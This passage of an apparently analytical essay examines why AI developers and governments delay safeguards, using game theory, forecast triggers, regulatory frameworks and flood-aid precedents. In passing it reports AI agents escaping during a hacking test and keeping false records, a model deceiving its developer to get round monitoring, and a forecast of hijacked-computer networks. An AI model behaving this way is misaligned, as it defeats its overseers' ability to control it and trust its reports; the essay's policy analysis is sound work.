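Companies face a similar imbalance. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains that society as a whole benefits from preparing for AI failures, while the costs fall on whoever has to slow development, restrict a product or pay for emergency capacity. Suppose a safeguard costs one company $20 million and saves ten million people $20 each. The public gains ten times what the company loses, but the company has a much stronger reason to lobby against the safeguard than any one person has to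 lobby for it.

A general slowdown of AI would hurt people besides the developers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. A politician who backs a slowdown therefore has to worry about voters' savings as well as corporate lobbying.

Managers also have to think about blame. If a company delays a product and the danger turns out to be imaginary, someone there can be blamed for the mistake, and rivals' sales show what it cost. If the whole industry suffers the same failure, each manager can say that nobody else did better.

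Public officials have also suffered for taking needless precautions. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an American army base, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness in a few hundred of them. The next administration removed David Sencer, the head of the federal disease-control agency, who had recommended the programme.

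A manager can have much less reason to take precautions against a disaster that would also hit every rival. Suppose a needless precaution would do 10 units of damage to a manager's career, and a disaster at the manager's company alone would do 90. Caution is then in the manager's interest if the chance of disaster is above 10%. If every rival would have the same disaster, and the damage to the manager's career fell to 5, caution would be in the manager's interest only if the chance were above about 67%.

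### The race as a two-company game

Competition gives developers another reason to wait. Suppose two developers share a market worth 100. If they go at the same speed, each gets 50. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 80 and the other gets 20. An AI catastrophe would cost each developer 100, whoever caused it. Its probability is 5% if both slow down, 20% if one races and 30% if both race.

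The numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives. Each company's payoff is its market share minus its expected loss. If both race, for example, each gets 50 − 30% × 100 = 20.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A races** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

Both companies would rather slow down and get 45 each than race and get 20. But if B slows down, A gets 60 by racing and 45 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and nothing by slowing down. Racing is better for A in either case, and B is in the same position, so both race. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and Axios uses the term for the AI companies.

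Whether the term fits depends on how much of the damage the companies would bear. Suppose each would lose 250 in a catastrophe. If B slowed down, A would do better to slow down as well (37.5 against 30), but if B raced, A would still do better to race (−25 against −30). An agreement could then hold without penalties, as long as each company could see that the other was keeping it. If each would lose more than 300, each would slow down whatever the other did.

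Leaders who believe that AI might kill everyone, themselves included, already have a reason to slow down, so they should mainly need reassurance that their rivals will too. A company whose products mostly hurt other people, as Grok's images did, has little reason to slow down until a law makes it pay for the damage.

### The letter and the essay

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The letter, reproduced in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is the situation shown in the table's game. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down later, but did not ask anyone to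 slow down yet.

It had 1,224 signatures at first and nearly 1,400 by early September, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. According to a count that thezvi quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed. xAI was missing, which matters because a single company that keeps racing can give all the others a reason to continue.

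Some people thought the letter was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that it hid the size of the danger behind phrases such as "emerging risks". thezvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and sensible because it let people with different fears sign the same request.

Dario Amodei's September essay went further and asked for slower progress now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face agents had shown what a misaligned group could do. He forecast that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

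The plan has three steps, and each asks something of governments:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, and the essay calls on governments to make other leading developers do the same.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments would have to support this, because some forms of it may be illegal.
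3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can check that they are keeping it.

The evaluators would let each company check whether the others were slowing down. If all the companies feared catastrophe enough, these checks would be sufficient to keep them from racing. Otherwise, the limits would need penalties that make racing less rewarding.

The legal difficulty in the second step is *antitrust* law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of an investigation may deter even cooperation that clearly makes AI safer. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies'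 request for an exemption "a ruse". Suspicion is reasonable, because a cartel might also want an agreement to release products more slowly, and such an agreement could save the companies money even if the danger were imaginary.

### Do companies really never slow down alone?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down somewhat by themselves, so the table's prediction that neither will is too strong. OpenAI paused some of its training after the intrusion, and Anthropic held back general releases in November. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

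The length of that wait is revealing. Amodei has proposed a compulsory pause of 60 to 90 days for every company. The two delays may not cover exactly the same work, but what Anthropic will do alone is between a sixth and a quarter of what it would accept if its rivals had to do it too. Real companies can slow down a little, which the table does not allow, and competition seems to limit how much. (Anthropic gave the same pressure as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause.)

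Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, credits Amodei with sincerity but thinks that commercial ambition comes first, writing that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf argues that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them when they get in its way.

Karpf's objection to the evaluators is stronger. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's employees will eventually apply to work there. In the situation the table describes, such evaluators would let companies claim to be slowing down without giving anyone much reason to believe them.

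### The race between countries

Governments have mostly refused the request. Two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Chinese state media described the proposal as an American plan to contain China, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Trump and the Chinese media each suspected that a slowdown would help the other side, as the game would lead us to expect.

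Fortune (2026) reports that some experts want an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with inspections and limits for both sides. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should therefore threaten to throttle trade unless China agrees to a mutual deal. This threat would change the incentives, though China might try harder to do without American trade. On a smaller scale, the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

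At home, Trump settled for a voluntary promise, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump described it as "morally binding". Because the accord carries no penalty, it doesn't change any of the numbers in the table. It could still help if the companies already fear catastrophe enough and the evaluators are good enough to reassure them about one another.

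Even companies and governments that want to cooperate may find it hard to agree on how much caution is enough. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to pay into a common fund to avert a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much money they needed.

Players have less reason to contribute when they don't know how much is needed to prevent a disaster. Suppose each player loses 15 if the disaster happens, and the group needs exactly 150 to prevent it. If the fund stands at 149, the player who adds the last unit gives up 1 and avoids losing 15. If the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200, one more unit cuts the chance of disaster by only one percentage point and saves the player 0.15 on average. Nobody knows how much restraint would make advanced AI safe, so each company can tell itself that a little more restraint on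 its part would hardly matter.

### When waiting is the right choice

Delay can also be right for everybody. Waiting has *option value* if a costly step will still be possible later and new information may show that it is unnecessary.

Suppose a safeguard costs 20 and prevents a loss of 200, and there is a 15% chance that the danger is real. Never buying the safeguard costs 30 on average, so the cost-loss rule favours buying it now. But suppose a cheap test will show within three months whether the danger is real. A company that waits for the result will need the safeguard in only 15% of cases, at an average cost of 3, which is 17 less than buying it now.

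This works only if the harm holds off until the safeguard is ready. Let *h* be the chance that a real danger does its damage before then. The average cost of waiting becomes:

0.15 × [h × 200 + (1 − h) × 20] = 3 + 27h

Waiting is cheaper than buying at once as long as *h* is below 63%. But if the response time is longer than the lead time, *h* is 100%, waiting costs 30, and the company might as well do nothing. The threshold falls as the potential loss grows. If the danger would cost 20,000, waiting is cheaper only when *h* is below about 0.6%.

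Irreversible harm reverses the argument for delaying safeguards. A company can add a safeguard next year, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and no one can undo a death. When only one of two choices can be undone, making that choice first keeps the other available. For AI, this usually means delaying the release rather than the safeguard.

Waiting is also pointless if nobody learns anything from it. For example, we would learn very little about the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic from a few years without one. Amodei makes a similar argument about slowing down AI itself. He argues that when people proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive or cheat in any serious way, so researchers could have learned little about how to prevent such behavior. Today's models are worth studying, in his view, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This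 is plausible, but the argument also serves the interests of his company, which spent the intervening three years building these models.

The July letter was in effect a request to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. If governments developed the tools in advance, they could act faster once they decided to, and so could wait longer for evidence.

### Two forecasts that overshot

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version. It warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It then released larger versions in stages. When it released the full version on 5 November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

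OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model can't explain much of the lack of reported misuse. Two young computer scientists published their own copy of the model in August 2019, using what they said was about $50,000 worth of computing, and little misuse came to light even after anyone could download the original. OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 but closer to several years early about language models in general, because criminals and propagandists later used much better models for the purposes it had listed. In May 2024 the company said it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models, though none of the campaigns seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them.

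OpenAI's caution was still defensible. It delayed GPT-2, a research model the company wasn't selling, by nine months, and gave outside researchers time to study how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it. The greater harm was to credibility. Mengesha points out that false alarms create pressure to relax the rules. Sceptics still bring up GPT-2 when a developer says a model is too dangerous to release.

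The other forecast was about deepfakes in the 2024 elections, when more than 60 countries voted. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and the Forum stressed the role AI might play. The same month, a robocall using a cloned version of President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary.

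The expected flood of AI election misinformation mostly did not arrive. Meta reported in December that AI content on political and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, then both at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes collected by *Wired* and found that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made most of the others cheaply without AI.

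Meta's figure leaves out private messages and anything the fact-checkers missed. Prevention may also have helped, since OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of American candidates in the month before the election. But free image generators could have made the same pictures, so this was largely a false alarm. It also did harm if it drew legislators' attention away from sexual deepfakes.

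The forecasters worried about deepfakes, but chatbots may turn out to influence voters more. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. However, the participants had agreed to the conversation, which most voters might not, so it is too early to say whether chatbots will affect real elections more than deepfakes did.

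### How an outsider can tell the difference

A company with good reasons to wait and a company that is stalling will both say they need more evidence, so what they do in the meantime is more informative. Those who are waiting sensibly gather the evidence and can say roughly when they will have it, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The US government, by contrast, issued its DNA-screening rules 15 months late and never explained what it was waiting for.

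Institutions that delay wisely also get ready to act. Anthropic worked on its ASL-3 safeguards for at least seven months before it knew whether its models needed them. By contrast, the United States cut the staff of its cyber agency while forecasts of AI hacking were getting worse. The cuts lengthened its response time and reduced the value of waiting.

A company can profit from a delay while other people carry the risk. Grok's pictures brought xAI extra traffic and harmed the women in them. A company's sacrifice is better evidence of good faith than an essay. Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while Anthropic went ahead with its own plans. But Basu adds that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the sacrifice may have been smaller than it sounded.

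People who are stalling often demand more proof of bad news than of good news. OpenAI counted a favourable trial of the flattering GPT-4o update as a reason to launch it, and went ahead despite its testers' unease. An outsider who sees this pattern repeatedly has reason to trust the next request for more evidence a little less.

Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months, counted from September 2026, gives a date between March and September 2027. The Take It Down Act, which hardly anyone in Congress opposed, took eleven months from introduction to signature. At that speed, a bill on the pace of AI introduced in January 2027 would be signed around December. If the forecast is about right, Congress has already waited too long to have a law ready in time.

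If the administration thinks the forecast is wrong, it could say what evidence would change its mind. But Trump's stated objection is that a slowdown would help China, and no test of an AI model could settle that. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, expects no major AI safety law or global agreement before a serious incident. Waiting for an incident would provide information, but only after the harm the law was supposed to prevent.

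## Commitments that a forecast can trigger

An institution can decide in advance what will make it act, so that it doesn't have to wait for an incident. An *incident trigger* is something that has already gone wrong. For example, OpenAI's new rule requires staff to pause an activity that sets off a severe security alert unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. A *test trigger* is a measured result, such as a model's score on a set of virology questions. A *forecast trigger* is a probability that something will happen by a given date.

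Which trigger is adequate depends mostly on how long the response takes. Stopping a test run takes minutes, so staff can wait for an alert. Adding a filter to a chatbot may take weeks, but a company usually has enough time to do it between a bad test result and a launch. Protecting a model's weights from foreign spies takes much longer, so a company that waits for a test result before starting will probably finish too late.

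### A safeguard that takes nine months

Suppose a developer needs nine months to build a safeguard. It costs 20 and would prevent a loss of 200 if a model crossed a certain capability threshold, so under the cost-loss rule it is worth buying above a probability of 10%. Forecasters give a 12% chance that one of the developer's models will cross the threshold within nine months. (To keep the sums simple, assume that crossing it without the safeguard always causes the loss.)

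A company with a forecast trigger at 10% starts building the safeguard today, while a company with a test trigger waits because all its current models are still below the threshold. If a model crosses the threshold in month nine, the first company finishes just in time. The second company starts in month nine and finishes in month 18, so it has a dangerous model without a safeguard for nine months.

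Forecast triggers do not guarantee protection. If the model crosses in month four, the first company is unprotected for five months, though that is still better than nine. Let R be the response time, t the time from the forecast to the crossing, and d the delay before a test detects the crossing:

gap with a test trigger = R + d

gap with a forecast trigger = R − t, or zero if t is longer than R

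The forecast should therefore cover a longer period than the response time. The chance of a crossing within 18 months is at least as high as the chance within nine, so a company that forecasts 18 months ahead will reach its 10% trigger sooner and have more time to build.

A test trigger can also work if the company stops work on the model until the safeguard is ready, which was the idea behind Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause. Building now costs 20 for certain. Waiting for the test means a 12% chance of paying 20 plus the cost of a pause, P, so it is cheaper on average if:

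0.12 × (20 + P) < 20

That is true whenever the pause costs less than about 147. A test trigger is then better, provided the company will actually pause. If outsiders doubt it will, they should prefer the forecast trigger, which requires a modest sum early instead of a large sacrifice later.

### The parts of a working commitment

A complete promise might read: "If an outside panel's median forecast gives at least a 10% chance that one of our models will pass a named test within nine months, our head of security will start building the safeguard within two weeks and finish it within nine months, using $20 million we have already set aside. If we miss the deadline, we lose a $40 million deposit. We may stop early only if the forecast falls below a level fixed in advance."

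Each part is there to prevent a particular kind of failure:

1. The question has to be one that an outsider can settle. It is better to ask about a capability than about a harm, because the safeguard may prevent the harm and then nobody can tell whether the forecast was right.
2. Independent forecasters should have nothing to gain from either answer.
3. The company should fix the probability before it sees the forecast. The cost-loss rule supplies the number.
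4. A named owner needs the authority to start the work without asking anyone. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its on-call staff thought they had such authority on 27 June.
5. Money set aside saves the owner from having to win a budget argument after the trigger has been met.
6. A deadline shows when the promise has been broken.
7. The penalty has to be larger than what the company saves by doing nothing. Breaking the promise saves $20 million here. If there is only an even chance that somebody will notice and enforce it, the penalty must be above $40 million.
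8. A rule for standing down stops the company from finishing a safeguard it no longer needs, or from abandoning one at the first good news.

The last of these needs a different probability threshold from the third. Once the company has spent $12 million of the $20 million, finishing costs only $8 million more, so continuing is worthwhile as long as the probability is above 4%. A company that stopped whenever the forecast fell below 10% would abandon work that was still worth finishing.

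### How aid agencies act on a flood forecast

Humanitarian organisations already make promises like this, called *forecast-based financing* or anticipatory action. For most of their history they raised money after a disaster. In November 2015 the Uganda Red Cross handed out water containers, soap and purification tablets because a flood forecast had passed a level agreed beforehand. In 2018 the international Red Cross movement set up a fund to pay for this kind of early action. A national Red Cross society writes a plan that names the forecast, the trigger level, the actions and the people responsible. Once the fund has approved the plan, it releases the money when the forecast reaches the trigger, without a new appeal to donors.

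The best-known example is from Bangladesh, where forecasts in early July 2020 showed a high probability of severe mid-month flooding along the Jamuna river. The United Nations' emergency fund released about $5 million within hours, and the World Food Programme sent some 23,000 households about $53 each, mostly before the water peaked.

Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues compared households that received the money with similar ones that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on bad terms, but most of these effects were modest. An earlier study of Red Cross payments before the 2017 floods in Bangladesh also found better access to food and less high-interest debt.

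These results show that the money helped, but they are weaker evidence that it helped because it came early. Neither study randomly chose who was paid, and both compared early cash with no cash, although the usual alternative is cash a few weeks later. The International Rescue Committee made the more useful comparison in north-east Nigeria, where it paid some households before a flood and others afterwards. It reported that those paid early did more to protect themselves and relied less on harmful ways of coping, such as skipping meals.

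Flood aid plans triggered by forecasts have nearly all the parts of a working commitment. Each forecast answers a specific question about the water at a named point on a river, and it comes from weather and flood services that do not spend the money. The plan sets the probability that triggers action, who is responsible for acting, the budget and the deadline. Red Cross plans also include a rule for stopping if the forecast changes before the aid goes out. Only the penalty is weak, since an agency that fails to act may lose its donors' trust but will not pay a fine.

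AI developers would find forecast-triggered commitments harder than aid agencies do. Hydrologists can check their flood forecasts against decades of records, but developers have no such record for the first time a model crosses a given threshold. The lack of a penalty for breaking a commitment also matters more for a company that would rather not build a safeguard at all than for an aid agency that wants to spend its money on the people in a flood's path.

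### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to a forecast trigger among the main rules for AI developers. It is part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, which is voluntary but which makers of the most advanced models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the Code must divide each major risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that its models have not reached.

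The developer must then estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other developers. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and keep gathering evidence for these estimates after a model goes on sale. METR's sample framework, written to help companies follow the Code, includes a section for current forecasts.

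A separate provision requires a developer to act if a model's risks are unacceptable, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. Before going on, the developer must take measures to make or keep the risks acceptable, which may include adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A company that had previously expected risks to arise later than they did would therefore have reason to leave a larger margin.

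However, the Code links forecasts to action only loosely. It sets no probability at which a company must act, and the provision doesn't define "soon". In the nine-month example, a company could report its 12% honestly and argue that an event with an 88% chance of not happening is not reasonably foreseeable. The Code also provides no independent forecasters. The company defines the tiers, makes the estimates and judges whether the risk is acceptable.

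Developers must give their unredacted frameworks, which include the estimates, to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for these models. This is useful only if somebody there can judge the estimates. In a statement published with the European Commission text, the independent experts who led the drafting warned that the office's staff were excellent but few and always facing urgent deadlines. As a result, it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI and think about what it meant for the office's work. The experts asked for a technical foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people. Without such staff, the estimates could sit unused, as EU intelligence reports did in a basement reading room before the Arab uprisings.

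### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties its commitments to test results. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could create new ones.

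Both promises take effect when a model reaches a specified level, which may be too late for a safeguard that takes months to put in place. OpenAI has sometimes started sooner, as it did with biology in June 2025, and it described its preparations for Astra's hacking ability as "applying the same principle". Starting early is good practice, but it is voluntary, so the company could decide not to do it.

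*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the Critical thresholds. This is a serious gap in an if-then commitment, because the company has named the condition but not decided on the action. The critique also finds that the framework requires only security controls for High ability in AI self-improvement. For High hacking ability, it probably also requires protection against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale.

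Google DeepMind sets its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at the point where a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Its early-warning tests are meant to show when a model is getting close to one. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Since September 2025 it has also reviewed the safety of some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. In April 2026 it added another set of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

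An early-warning test relies on an implicit forecast of how fast models will improve, as did the buffer in Anthropic's old test schedule. The company has to set the alarm level based on that forecast and on its response time, so outsiders can check the level only if the company publishes both.

### Three American state laws

*California SB 53* (2025) made safety frameworks, previously voluntary, a legal duty for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that defines thresholds for *catastrophic risk*, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also apply safeguards "based on the results of assessments", so test results trigger the safeguards.

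New York and Illinois have largely copied this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reached its final form in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's law, SB 315, was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework and audit duties start a year later.

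None of the framework or reporting duties in these laws requires a forecast, so a developer could meet them all without estimating when its models will become dangerous.

| Rule | Does it require a forecast? | Does it attach action to one? | Does it cover internal models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, of when models will exceed the highest tier reached | Partly: the developer must act on risks that will foreseeably soon be unacceptable | Yes, during development and use, but probably not if the developer never sells the model |
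| OpenAI's framework | No | No, though OpenAI has sometimes acted early | Fully at Critical, partly at High |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No, but early-warning tests imply one | Safeguards start before a model reaches a critical level | Some large-scale uses |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes, with regular risk summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Yes, with regular risk summaries |
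| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No | Yes, with regular risk summaries and a yearly audit of compliance |

The state laws are surprisingly strong on internal models. A developer must review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose a different schedule, but in New York the state's new AI office must agree to it. It is less clear whether an unfinished model in a hacking test, like most of OpenAI's escaped agents, counts as internally used.

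The laws also have incident triggers, but these require only a report, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. In all three states, a developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, and loss of control or theft of a model's weights if somebody is hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Regulators would want to hear about a near miss the size of the Hugging Face intrusion, but it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' false records met the deception condition.

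These laws could still let a state enforce a forecast trigger if a developer wrote one into its framework. Developers have to follow their own frameworks, and New York can fine them if they don't. Illinois will have compliance checked by outside auditors who can see unredacted documents and have no financial interest in the company. But New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which would not discourage a company from skipping a $20 million safeguard. Companies also have a reason to promise less, because they can be punished only for breaking promises they have made.

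### Sharing plans before a crisis

All these rules deal with one developer at a time. Mengesha argues that organisations also need to know what the others will do, and proposes a public Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a library of crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of power grids and similar systems, and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside for it. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and overlaps in these plans, and the scenarios would be improved using lessons from drills and real incidents.

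The benefit is clearest when one plan depends on another. Suppose a model copies itself onto rented computers. The developer may be counting on the cloud company to switch them off within an hour, while the cloud company's plan requires a court order that takes three days. Each plan looks sensible by itself, and the two organisations would discover the conflict only during the crisis.

Other fields have partial versions of such commitments. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators use a common scale for the severity of accidents, so nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency. Both systems grew out of long experience, but Mengesha argues that governments may not have decades to learn from AI accidents, so they have to build the arrangements in advance.

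A company could easily file an impressive plan that it has no intention of following. To discourage this, the registry would use deposits that organisations lose if they don't act when their own trigger is met. Good plans could also earn lighter regulation, access to public computing or government contracts. Mengesha thinks openness alone might improve coordination substantially, even without legal force. This seems right for honest misunderstandings like the one over the court order, but openness would do much less to make a company carry out a plan that it understands and would rather not follow.

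Companies have reasons to resist a fixed trigger. It limits what managers can decide later, and a vague plan leaves room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Companies would not necessarily have to publish their plans, though, because the proposal allows the authority to share individual filings only with the organisations concerned.

### Preparing without predicting

The main alternative to forecast triggers is to build emergency capacity that would be useful whatever happens. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) make the fullest version of this argument in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They criticise governments for ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.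 The British assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, so it is likely to miss new dangers from AI.

They view if-then commitments based on tests more favorably, describing them as tripwires. A tripwire lets people decide who will act and how without knowing when action will be needed. But it works only if the response is quick, as the nine-month example showed.

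Their method starts with scenarios in four areas: cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control over AI, and the concentration of power. In each area, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. They then ask which abilities a government would need in each scenario, whether officials could use them in time, and whether anything else could take their place.

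In a pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions quickly and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. If that result holds up, a government could start with those two without first settling how likely each danger is. The ranking changed when the researchers counted only abilities that would decide the outcome. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use in 32%.

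These figures are only illustrations, because the team rated just 13 of 65 abilities, and at most two people rated each. Mengesha and colleagues make no stronger claim for them. The pilot also suggests that general capacity may be expensive, because in some loss-of-control scenarios 12 of the 13 abilities had no substitute, so a government lacking any one of them might fail.

A simple calculation supports the approach better than the pilot does. Suppose a government faces five unrelated dangers, each with a 4% chance of causing a loss of 200. Each danger has an expected loss of 8, and a safeguard against it costs 20, so no single forecast would justify buying one. But the five expected losses add up to 40. An emergency team that costs 15 and would halve the loss from any of the dangers saves 20 on average, so it is worth having, but a government with only forecast triggers would never create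 it.

General capacity is also the only one of these remedies that helps much against a danger nobody has imagined. No forecast could have triggered a response to emergent misalignment, because nobody would have thought to write the forecasting question. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly made society's resilience a fourth main area of AI safety research, on the grounds that recent incidents show prevention alone to be insufficient. But a crisis team is a poor substitute for existing safeguards. Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many of those incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

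Forecasting and general capacity complement each other. General capacity shortens the response time. If good preparation cuts it from nine months to three, the gap left by a test trigger shrinks by the same amount, and forecasters don't have to look as far ahead. Forecasts are still needed for slow, specialised safeguards, such as replacing the cryptography in every bank. Building general capacity also involves some prediction, because planners choose which scenarios to prepare for. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which tilted the list towards terrorist attacks.

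### Who makes the forecast

A forecast trigger gives the company a new reason to want a low number, because it has to spend $20 million if the forecast is 12% but not if it is 9%. Scoring forecasters on their accuracy only weakly discourages such small distortions. The Brier score, a common method, penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 12% can expect a penalty of 0.1056 for reporting 12% and 0.1065 for reporting 9%.

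Outsiders could hardly detect the distortion from the forecasting record either. They would need about 400 settled forecasts to tell a 9% event from a 12% one with any confidence, and no company will cross 400 thresholds. The forecasters therefore must not work for the company or depend on it for future business.

Independent forecasters usually have less information than people inside the company. METR, for example, had to leave Anthropic's predictions about its future models out of its published review. A company could let outside forecasters see private results under a confidentiality agreement and publish only their probability. It could also spread its commitments over several thresholds instead of tying them all to 10%, for instance by paying for design work at 5%, starting construction at 10% and ordering everything else at 20%. Lowering a forecast from 12% to 9% would then save the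 company less money.

The company can also manipulate the question. If it can redefine the threshold, as Anthropic did twice in four months, it can keep the probability low without influencing the forecasters. It can pick a panel that expects slow progress, since experts' estimates of when AI will reach a given level differ greatly. The commitment should fix the test and the method for choosing the panel before anyone makes a forecast, and somebody outside the company should decide whether a model has passed.

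Honest forecasters can be wrong, and they have erred in both directions on biological risk. A forecast trigger should therefore add to the test trigger instead of replacing it, so that the work starts as soon as either is met.

### Acting in vain

A company that builds a safeguard when the forecast probability is 12% should expect not to need it 88% of the time. Over 25 such decisions, it spends 500 on safeguards and avoids losses of 600, because about three of the thresholds are crossed. The policy saves more than it costs, but the other 22 decisions will look like mistakes to anyone who judges them one at a time.

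The financial loss is bearable, but the loss of credibility may not be, as happened on a small scale with GPT-2. Aid workers also worry about this, and call it "acting in vain". They deal with it partly by telling donors beforehand how often to expect it, and partly by choosing actions that help even without a flood, such as giving a poor family $53.

Some AI safeguards are useful even if the forecast is wrong. Faster software repairs help against human hackers, and DNA screening would be worth having even if chatbots had never been invented. Other safeguards have no use if the forecast is wrong, and a long pause is the most expensive of these. It makes sense to adopt the first kind even when the predicted risk has a low probability, and to require much stronger evidence for the second.

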